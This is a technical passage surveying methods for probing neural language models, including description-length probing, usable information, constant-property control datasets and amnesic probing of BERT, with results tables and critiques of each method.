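Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept Hewitt and Liang's data and random tags but changed the score. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If both already have the same probe p, the cost is

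−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of activation hᵢ. This is the probe's total loss. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender has to pay for that too. A probe that has memorised thousands of words is expensive to send. Voita and Titov count its cost in two ways.

The variational code sends the probe explicitly:

L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution α over the probe's weights θ. Training produces a second distribution β, and the expectation E is taken over weights drawn from β. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. It is close to zero for a weight that can stay close to α and grows when the weight has to be precise. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimises the sum, which also removes units the probe doesn't need.

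The online code never sends the weights. It works like this:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels with a uniform code, which treats all tags as equally likely.
2. Both sides train the same probe on these labels, from the same random starting point.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block of labels.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with larger blocks. The last block is half the data.

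With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels of block i+1 | activations of block i+1)

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe that needs few examples becomes accurate early and saves bits on everything that follows.

The training set has 950,028 labels from 45 tags. A uniform code uses log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 bits per label, or about 5.2 million bits in all. The table shows the variational code length in kilobits (thousands of bits) for an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context.

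| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits, about 0.49 per label compared with 0.09 for the real tags. The online code gives similar results, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Training also left a smaller probe for the real tags, with 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

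At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word like "love" always has the same vector at this layer, so the probe can't distinguish the noun from the verb, but the word's random tag never changes. The random tags still take more bits to encode, because the probe has to store each word's tag separately.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe designs. At layer 0, eight of them were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but all ten needed fewer bits to encode the real tags. At layer 1, the real tags took 82 to 85 kilobits and the random tags took 468 to 648, with the smallest probes needing the most. So the choice of probe still affects the size of the gap, but not its direction.

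Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a harder test. On a larger corpus, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above them. Encoding the tags took 483 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 273 from the first random layer and 209 from the first trained layer. The difference between trained and random is clearer than in the accuracies (97.8 and 95.7 per cent), but the random layer still gave about three quarters of the trained layer's reduction relative to the word vectors. With the online code, that share was a little over three fifths.

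The number of bits assigned to a probe also depends on conventions. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the researchers who made the mutual-information argument, objects that one can choose the prior distribution α to favour almost any probe. This objection applies to the variational code. The online code has no such prior, but its result depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes.

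### Information that a stated class of probe can use

Encryption is a good example of the difference between having information and being able to use it. An encrypted message contains everything the original does, so its mutual information with the topic of the message is the same, but a reader without the key learns nothing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this into the definition. For a set V of permitted probes, let H_V(T | R) be the lowest expected loss that any of them can achieve, and H_V(T) the lowest they can achieve without the activation. The usable information is then

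I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information if V, the set of allowed probes, contains every possible function. If V contains only linear probes, usable information measures what a weighted sum can extract. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, so a later layer can have more of it than an earlier one.

For ordinary softmax probes, H_V(T) equals H(T), so a researcher who trains a linear probe computes the same number, H(T) − H_q(T | R), on both accounts. On Pimentel's account, this number is a lower bound on the total information, and a better probe would raise it. On Xu's account, it estimates the information available to linear probes, and an MLP would measure a different quantity. Large probes are therefore suited only to estimating the total. Since the total is already known to equal the information in the sentence,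 the information available to linear probes is usually more interesting.

Usable information does not reflect how many examples a probe needs, because it is defined by the best probe in the class. Description length does reflect this number, so the two measures complement each other, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021).

They used usable information to test whether ELMo's first layer does better than its second on part of speech only because words are easier to identify there, a question the control tasks had left open. They gave a linear probe both the word vector and the layer's activation, and compared it with a probe given the word vector and a row of zeros. The difference between the two scores measures only what the activation adds to the word vector. Subtracting the word vectors' score from each layer's score wouldn't settle the question,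 because a layer may have lost some of the information in the word vectors.

| Extra information in bits | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags, simple subtraction | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Coarse tags, with the word vector supplied | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Fine tags, simple subtraction | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fine tags, with the word vector supplied | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 for coarse tags and to 0.01 for fine ones. Most of that lead came from information already in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But the second layer doesn't overtake the first, although it did when they ranked the layers by selectivity.

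Someone still has to choose V. *Pareto Probing* avoids a single choice by training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, over a fixed range of complexity, gives one score for each kind of activation. One measure of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix, which is a rough measure of how large the weights are. Another is how well the probe can fit the training set after the labels have been shuffled word by word.

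With the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot vectors may have had an unfair advantage, since they were trained along with the probe and the penalty covers only the probe's matrix, but fastText did not have this advantage. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the task, since looking up each word in a table of training labels already gives 86 per cent accuracy on English. When the probe had to find every word's parent in the sentence's tree, the shuffled-label measure gave BERT a score of 0.57 on English, fastText 0.40 and one-hot vectors 0.32. BERT also led in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

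### The same measures on larger models

Recent work mostly measures accessible information. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured usable information about the context across the layers of several Llama models. It found that this information rose over part of the network, then levelled off or fell, and was generally higher in intermediate layers than in the last one.

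Other papers have also adopted description length, with some changes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code to measure how easily a probe can learn gender from a model's activations. It defines compression as the online length divided by the uniform length, the inverse of Voita and Titov's ratio, so lower is better. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the code to Chronos, a time-series model, and adds a control task whose labels a good probe should fail to compress.

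Researchers still use mutual information when they first discard part of the activation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained MLP probes to predict a small language model's later activations, but the results were inconclusive. The study instead compressed the activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between the codes. After such compression, the input no longer fixes the amount of information.

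The data-processing inequality has also found a practical use, as an upper limit. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes on large language models, with a floor based on short sequences of characters or words in the text. The ceiling is set to 1 because nobody can compute it for these tasks. The first row gives R², the share of the variation that a prediction explains, and the other rows give accuracy.

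| Property | Floor from the text | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 (Llama-2 7B), 0.36 (70B) |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The user's attributes were almost as easy to read from the conversation as from the activations. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal those attributes, so the high accuracy is no evidence either way about what the model represents. The truth probe recovered 94 per cent of the available range, calculated as (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49). Wording cues learned from number comparisons don't help with translations, so this probe must have used information in the activations that the simple text features lacked.

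Garg notes that the method does not test causal use. Mutual information, gain, description length and usable information do not test it either, because they depend only on activations and labels. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, counts information as a representation only if the model itself can use it, and treats successful decoding by a probe as a simple test of this. But the researcher chooses the class of probe, while the model's later layers compute one fixed function that may not use what a linear probe can extract.

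## Tense in inference models: a property encoded though the task never needed it

If probe accuracy showed which properties a model relies on, accuracy for a property should fall when the training data give the model no reason to rely on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Given the premise "A man played the guitar", the hypothesis "A man made music" follows, "Nobody made music" contradicts it, and "The man was a professional" may or may not be true.

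Tense can matter in this task, because "She sold the house" implies that she owned it but not that she owns it. Ravichander and colleagues removed such differences by keeping only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. They call the result a control dataset. It changes the data the model learns from, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, which changes the labels given to the probe.

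### Training with and without variation in tense

MultiNLI, a standard collection of inference problems, has 392,702 training pairs, of which 69,652 passed the past-tense filter. A model trained on so few pairs could differ from one trained on all of them for reasons unrelated to tense. Ravichander and colleagues therefore trained the comparison model on the same number of MultiNLI pairs, with mixed tenses. They did the same for subject number and object number, keeping only singular subjects in one dataset and only singular objects in another.

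Each model turns the premise and the hypothesis into one vector each and compares the two. The simplest encoder, CBOW, adds up the word vectors. The others are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions. They form the sentence vector from the last state, the average of all states, or the maximum of each coordinate across all states.

The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on the frozen sentence vectors. Its sentences were split equally between the two tenses. As in the original tense task of Conneau and colleagues, no target verb form appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on memorised target verb forms, but it could still use clues from other verbs in the sentence.

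The table gives the probe's accuracy. "Constant" means the property never varied in the model's training data. Chance is 50 per cent throughout.

| Encoder | Tense: constant | Tense: mixed | Subject number: constant | Subject number: mixed | Object number: constant | Object number: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 82.20 | 82.36 | 75.69 | 76.55 | 74.38 | 75.49 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.79 | 82.93 | 78.81 | 79.53 | 75.48 | 76.11 |
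| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.04 | 81.14 | 79.51 | 78.56 | 72.44 | 74.79 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 78.44 | 80.43 | 78.90 | 81.52 | 72.82 | 72.65 |

With the averaging BiLSTM, the probe predicted tense with 82.79 per cent accuracy when tense was useless for the task and 82.93 per cent when the training data mixed tenses. Probe accuracy was higher for models trained on mixed data in ten of the twelve comparisons, but the average gain across all twelve was only 0.8 points. Training on mixed data may have added a little information about tense, but most of the probe's accuracy did not depend on that training.

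The constant-tense models had also learned the inference task. On past-tense test pairs, the averaging BiLSTM answered 65.08 per cent correctly and its comparison model answered 63.53 per cent correctly. Always guessing the most common answer would score 37.90 per cent.

Ravichander and colleagues' filter labelled tense with rules based on an automatic parser. These rules matched the original labels of the probing sentences only 89.37 per cent of the time, so some training pairs probably differed in tense. The filter also covered only main verbs, so a sentence like "She said that she lives in Paris" could remain. The training data still contained some present-tense verbs, although the tense of the main verb could hardly help the models choose an answer.

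### Could the model still respond to tense?

Ravichander and colleagues changed the training data, not the activations, so they did not test directly whether the models use tense. A property that never varied in training can still affect the output when it varies later. In the simplest case, a classifier computes a score

s = w·x + ut + b

where x holds the other features, t is 1 for past tense and 0 for present, and b is a constant. If every training sentence is in the past tense, the training data constrain only the sum u + b. The weight u can have any value, and on a present-tense sentence the score would change by u.

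The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that high probe accuracy does not show that a property helped the model learn its task. The experiment does not show that the comparison models used tense, since MultiNLI may seldom require it. To compare probe accuracy between models that use a property and models that do not, researchers would first need another way to determine which models use it.

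### How much came from the word vectors

All these models started with GloVe vectors, which reflect how often words occur near each other in a large body of text, and training on inference then adjusted those vectors. A probe on the finished model therefore measures the combined result of two training tasks. To separate their effects, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on ordinary MultiNLI, starting from either GloVe vectors or random ones.

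| Encoder | Tense: GloVe | Tense: random | Subject number: GloVe | Subject number: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 83.74 | 60.14 | 76.91 | 67.01 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.48 | 61.40 | 76.53 | 67.68 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 78.34 | 62.89 | 73.96 | 69.51 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 74.61 | 62.96 | 71.82 | 67.45 |

With random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. The probe lost about 65 per cent of its margin over chance for the averaging BiLSTM, and between 47 and 70 per cent across the four encoders. For subject and object number, the loss was only 19 to 42 per cent, so pretrained vectors are the main source of the margin for tense but not for number.

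The split between verb forms helps explain the drop. If "walked" and "jumped" already have similar vectors, a probe trained on one can recognise the other as past tense. With random vectors, inference training has to create that similarity, and many verbs appear too rarely for it to do so.

An earlier result also suggests that training on inference did not make tense readable. Conneau and colleagues read tense with 84.9 per cent accuracy from an untrained last-state BiLSTM that used fixed pretrained word vectors. After training on inference, accuracy fell to 79.7 per cent. Accuracy for subject number fell from 84.7 to 79.3 per cent.

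Ravichander and colleagues found that even models with word vectors trained from scratch encoded properties their task did not require, so pretrained vectors do not fully explain the result.

### A letter that carries no information

With real sentences, it is hard to know exactly which properties a task requires. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built an artificial inference task from strings of the letters a, b and c. The hypothesis follows from the premise if both start with the same letter, which is always a or b. For example, "ab" follows from "a", but "ba" does not. The probe is trained to detect whether a string contains a c, which can appear anywhere except the first position.

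They trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 pairs in each of four versions of the task. In the probe's training data, they inserted c at random so that the first letter did not predict its presence. Guessing the more common label would score 50.2 per cent.

| Version | Where c occurs in the model's training data | Probe accuracy on c |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | In a random half of the strings | 90.3 |
| Uncorrelated | In premises that start with a | 93.6 |
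| Partial | In premises and hypotheses that start with a | 91.08 |
| Full | In both strings whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0 |

All four models solved their task perfectly. In the noise version, c carries no information about the answer, yet the probe detects it with 90.3 per cent accuracy. In the full version, c alone is enough to determine the answer. Probe accuracy does not rise steadily with the usefulness of c, since it is lower in the partial version, where c can replace a as a clue, than in the uncorrelated version, where c does not help.

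Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. It may occur because the sentence vector has more units than the task needs. When they varied its size between 10 and 600 units, the probe tended to be less accurate on smaller vectors, while the models' task accuracy hardly changed. The results do not show whether training strengthened the encoding of the property or only preserved what an untrained recurrent network would encode.

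### Does training discard what the task doesn't need?

If every training sentence has the same tense, using tense can neither improve the classifier's answers nor cause mistakes, so training creates little pressure to remove information about it. A property that varies independently of the answer is a tougher test, because a classifier that responded to it would make mistakes. The letter c in the noise version is one such property, and a probe could still detect it.

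Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same with real text. They trained recurrent networks on tweets, balancing the writers' race, gender and age against the task labels. A new classifier predicted race with 64.5 per cent accuracy from a network trained to judge sentiment, and with 71.5 per cent accuracy from one trained to detect whether a tweet had mentioned another user. Chance was 50 per cent. A network trained directly to predict race reached 83.9 per cent, so the other two networks still held much of the information. The race labels were estimated partly from the words in the tweets, which makes race unusually easy to recover here.

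Training can nevertheless weaken irrelevant properties. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers to recognise shape, texture or colour while the other two varied independently. Linear probes generally decoded the irrelevant properties less accurately from the trained networks than from an untrained one, but still above chance. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) reports that fine-tuning pretrained transformers on film-review sentiment made it harder for probes to detect swapped neighbouring words. Across the paper's experiments, fine-tuning changed probe accuracy mainly in the higher layers, and sometimes raised it.

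The objection therefore weakens the constant-tense experiment, but probe accuracy still does not show that a model uses a property. Pressure to discard a property can lower a probe's accuracy while leaving it above chance.

### What follows when a property is suppressed

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to force the information out. They added a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to read the property from the sentence vector during training. The encoder is trained to minimise

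task loss − λ × adversary's loss

so it has to solve the task while making the adversary fail. The number λ sets how much weight the second goal gets. Afterwards, a fresh probe checks whether the property is still readable.

If the property is gone and the model still does its task well, Ravichander and colleagues take this as evidence that the task did not need the property. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The property may have been necessary, but suppressing tense might also have removed information about which verb the sentence contains, or the extra goal might have made the task harder to learn. They therefore do not treat a drop as evidence that the property was needed.

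Even the more informative outcome is hard to obtain, because an encoder can learn to defeat one particular adversary without removing the information. In the noise version of the letter task, suppression appeared complete, with the adversary scoring between 39 and 49 per cent. But fresh probes found c with 94.5 to 100 per cent accuracy, higher than the 90.3 per cent without suppression. Suppression worked best in the uncorrelated version, where fresh probes still reached 62.26 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg had seen the same problem with race. Their adversary scored 49.0 per cent, but a fresh classifier of the same design reached 56.0 per cent on the same data.

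Even if a model stays accurate after retraining successfully suppresses c, the original model may have used c. In the full version, a model can find the answer from either c or the first letters. If the original model used only c, retraining it with c suppressed could produce an equally accurate model that uses the first letters. This would show only that the task doesn't need c. Deleting a property from an already trained model, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, avoids this substitution if no retraining follows.

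### From sentence encoders to large pretrained models

Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work. We can learn little about large language models from their percentages, but their argument about training tasks applies even more strongly to such models. GloVe vectors gave the inference models information about tense before they had seen an inference problem. A pretrained language model starts with far more of this kind of information, because tense, number and many other properties help it predict words. A probe may therefore find these properties whatever task the model is then given.

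A property can even be useless for the next word and still serve the training objective. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given token:

- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next token.
- Pre-caching: later tokens can retrieve it through attention, so it helps with predictions further on.
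- Circuit sharing: the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others.

One experiment used a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Probes could still read the state of these squares, though less well than the state of relevant squares. Direct learning had no clear effect on how the model represented the irrelevant squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both strengthened the representation. In small models trained on children's stories, by contrast, blocking pre-caching made word prediction much worse but hardly affected how well probes read parts of speech and grammatical relations. Those features arose mostly because they helped predict the next word.

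This matters for tests of use. For features in Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained language model, Rofin and colleagues removed each feature at one token and compared the change in later predictions with the change in the next one:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

A feature with a high Q may look unused if a researcher checks only the next token. A claim that a feature is "not needed" must therefore specify the task and the outputs the researcher measured.

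Transformers can also contain readable information that has little effect on their output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes on image transformers trained to count objects could read the count from the objects' final-layer activations, although patching those activations no longer changed the answer. The constant-property method is harder to apply to large language models, because it would require repeating pretraining on text filtered so that the property never varies, which is hardly possible for something as common as tense.

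## Part of speech in BERT: deleting a property and measuring the damage

Ravichander and colleagues had to train a new model for every property they tested. Elazar and colleagues used a method that takes less compute, which they called amnesic probing. They kept the trained BERT model as it was, deleted a property from its activations and measured the effect on its output. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should become less accurate when that information is deleted. If accuracy stays the same, the property probably wasn't contributing much at that point in the network.

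The experiments used the smaller standard version of BERT, which has 12 layers and activations with 768 coordinates. The main experiment deleted a property from the last layer's activations and passed the result to the output layer, which turns each activation into a predicted word.

### Deleting a property in rounds

Because a single projection can leave the property readable along other directions, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the projection, a method they call iterative nullspace projection. The nullspace of a matrix W is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. If W holds the weights of a linear probe, every activation in its nullspace gets the same scores, so the probe can't tell one from another. Elazar and colleagues applied the method as follows:

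1. Run labelled text through BERT and store the activations of 100,000 random tokens.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the property from them.
3. Project all the activations onto the probe's nullspace.
4. Train a new probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat.
5. Stop when a new probe scores within one point of the majority-class baseline on held-out data.
6. Combine the projections into one matrix P, replace each activation h with Ph, and let the rest of the model run.

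For a property with two labels, each round removes one direction, and after n rounds

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and each w is a probe's direction scaled to length 1. Simple subtraction works because the directions are at right angles to each other. After the first round, no activation has a component along w₁, so a probe that starts from zero weights and learns from these activations never acquires one either. A property with k labels can lose up to k directions per round.

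Ravfogel and colleagues first tried the method on gender in GloVe word vectors. Beforehand, a linear probe separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After ten rounds, a new linear probe scored 54.4 per cent, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", only lowered the score to 80.7 per cent. After 35 rounds, a linear probe scored 49.3 per cent, but an MLP probe still scored 85.0 per cent. The method therefore removes only the information that linear probes can use, and Elazar and colleagues describe what it removes as an approximation of the property.

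### Two controls for other damage

Removing any part of an activation can make predictions worse. The random-direction control measures this general damage by removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. Elazar and colleagues count a property as used only if deleting it harms predictions more than the random deletion does.

The deleted directions may also contain information that merely correlates with the property, as a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues tried to detect this with gold-label restoration. They assigned each label a vector of 32 numbers, attached the true label's vector to the erased activation, and trained these vectors together with an enlarged output layer. Even if accuracy recovers, the deletion may have removed other information that the model doesn't need once it has the label.

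Elazar and colleagues argue in an appendix that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't suit this experiment as a third control. A probe for random labels relies on word identity, so deleting its directions makes words harder to tell apart, which is bound to hurt a model whose task is to predict words. A large drop would therefore be weak evidence about whether the deletion of real parts of speech was sound. When they ran the test anyway, accuracy fell more slowly than when they deleted the real property, but faster than when they deleted random directions.

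### Results when BERT can see the word

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties: dependency labels, fine part of speech (45 tags), coarse part of speech (12 tags), entity labels for names, whether a token starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. Before deletion, BERT predicted 94.12 per cent of words correctly on the data for the first three properties and 94.00 per cent on the data for the others. These figures are high because the input included the word to be predicted. The last three columns give word-prediction accuracy.

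| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Property deleted | Random deletion | Gold labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Entity label | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
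| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Deleting coarse part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32.2 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by 4.5. For fine part of speech, the drops were 81.8 and 37.7 points. BERT's output layer evidently depends on something in the directions that the part-of-speech probes found.

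A probe identifies phrase starts with 85.12 per cent accuracy, far above the 59.25 per cent majority-class baseline, yet deleting that information raised word-prediction accuracy by 0.21 points. Deleting information about phrase ends raised it by 0.32 points. The full distribution over possible words also hardly changed, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.01 for both phrase properties, compared with 3.21 for coarse part of speech.

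The restored scores should be compared with a higher baseline than the original 94 per cent, because the model has received extra information and training. When Elazar and colleagues gave the labels to a model with intact activations, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points, to around 97 or 98 per cent. Against that baseline, accuracy recovers fully for coarse part of speech but falls about 5 points short for fine part of speech and about 24 points short for dependency labels.

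Some of the recovery may come from the retraining rather than the labels. A fair test would also retrain the output layer on the erased activations without labels, but the published results don't include this comparison.

### Results when the word is hidden

BERT learned to predict hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mask in place of each word it had to predict. With the masks, accuracy before deletion was 56.98 per cent for the first three properties and 57.71 per cent for the others.

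| Property | Directions removed | Property deleted | Random deletion | Gold labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Entity label | 95 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 35 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

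When the word is masked, deleting phrase boundaries does slightly more harm than random deletion, by 0.57 points for starts and 1.08 for ends. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this counts as use, but they report no margin of error for differences this small. The finding that BERT's last layer does not need phrase boundaries is therefore clearest when the word is visible.

The mistakes BERT makes after losing coarse part of speech are also informative. The table gives its accuracy for different kinds of hidden word.

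| Hidden word | Before | Random deletion | Coarse part of speech deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 |
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 |

English has only a few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one almost gives the answer, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. After the deletion, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences. It mistook 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks for nouns or verbs, up from 200 before the deletion. A model that had lost part-of-speech information would be expected to make such errors, but losing a correlated property such as word frequency could also cause them, since determiners and conjunctions are among the most common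 words.

Elazar and colleagues also deleted single distinctions, such as determiners versus everything else. Deleting the determiner distinction caused a drop of 5.94 points and deleting the noun distinction caused one of 1.19, while the random controls caused drops of at most 0.92. Every deletion used 60 rounds, so this comparison is fairer than the one between whole properties.

### Deleting almost the whole activation

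For dependency labels, the random-direction control is a weak test because the method removes almost every dimension. It ran for 18 rounds and removed 41 directions in each, one per label, for a total of 738 out of 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions cuts accuracy from 94.12 to 12.31 per cent. Deleting the property instead cuts it by 87 points, only about 5 more than the random removal, so nearly all of the drop could be general damage.

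The number of directions is also an imperfect measure of how much the method removes. With hidden words, the count reached 820, which is more than the number of dimensions in the space, so some of the probes' directions must have overlapped. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependency labels and counted 779 directions but measured a loss of only 629 dimensions. Random directions practically never overlap like this, so a control that removes the same number of them can remove more dimensions than the deletion it is supposed to match.

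In the hidden-word experiment, both deletions gave the same accuracy, 4.67 per cent, because both removed the entire activation. Adding the gold labels then raised accuracy to 20.46 per cent, which is what dependency labels can achieve alone. With the word visible, adding them brought accuracy to 73.78 per cent, so much of that recovery must rely on information that survived the deletion and that the output layer learned to use during retraining. A high restored score is therefore weaker evidence of a clean deletion than it seems.

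Some of the damage may also be avoidable with fewer projections. In experiments on gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that most effects of repeated projection appear after linear probes can no longer detect gender.

Researchers now commonly expect a random-direction control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes its own deletion experiments as uncontrolled because they lack one. Removing the same number of random directions is not a sufficient control if activations vary much less along them than along the probe's directions, because removing them then changes little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore compares each probe direction with 200 random ones along which activations vary by a similar amount, within 20 per cent.

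Steering can have the opposite problem, because adding a random vector may create an activation unlike those the model normally produces and so do more damage than adding a meaningful vector of the same length. To test for this, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) draws its random vectors from a set of directions learned from the model's own activations.

### What six properties can show about a correlation

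Elazar and colleagues also asked whether a probe's accuracy predicts how important a property is. They report a Spearman correlation of 8.5 with a p-value of 0.871 and conclude that the two are unrelated. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings and normally runs from −1 to 1, so 8.5 must be a percentage. The figure is reproducible from their results with the word visible. Let d be the difference between a property's rank by probe accuracy and its rank by word-prediction accuracy after deletion. The squared differences add up to 32, which gives

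ρ = 1 − 6 × 32 / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 0.086

High accuracy after deletion means low importance, so the correlation with importance is −0.086.

With only six properties, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with either no relation or a strong one.

The correlation also depends on how one measures probe accuracy. The entity probe ranks first largely because its majority-class baseline is so high. Scoring each probe by its margin over that baseline moves entity labels to last place and changes the correlation with accuracy lost to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish this correlation either, but the change shows that the original one is weak evidence.

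Accuracy lost is a doubtful measure of a property's importance because it ranks the six properties in the same order as the number of directions removed, from dependency labels down to phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues warn that these differences in number make it hard to say which property matters most. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one property that a probe can read but the model does not need is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee use.

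### When a drop does not mean use

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that deleting a property can harm a model that never used it, when the property correlates with the model's task. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear probe for such a property will give some weight to features that the task needs, even if the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy.

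Suppose an activation has two coordinates, of which the first matters for the task and the second encodes gender. The model's answer depends only on whether the first is positive. A probe for gender should use the direction (0, 1), but because the two coordinates are correlated, it learns (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out this direction turns (1, 3) into (−0.8, 0.6), which changes the model's answer. It turns (1, −3) into (2.08, −1.56), which leaves the answer the same. The two original activations differ only in gender, which had no effect on the model's answer before the deletion but affects it afterward.

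Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on examples in which the property never varied, much like Ravichander and colleagues' constant-tense models. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the deleted property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the deletion, repeated projection eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance.

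As with constant tense, a property that never varied in training could still have influenced the classifier. Kumar and colleagues checked this directly in a synthetic task, where the classifier detected number words and they could change the property, sentence length, in the text. At one level of correlation, after several rounds of deletion, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the deletion.

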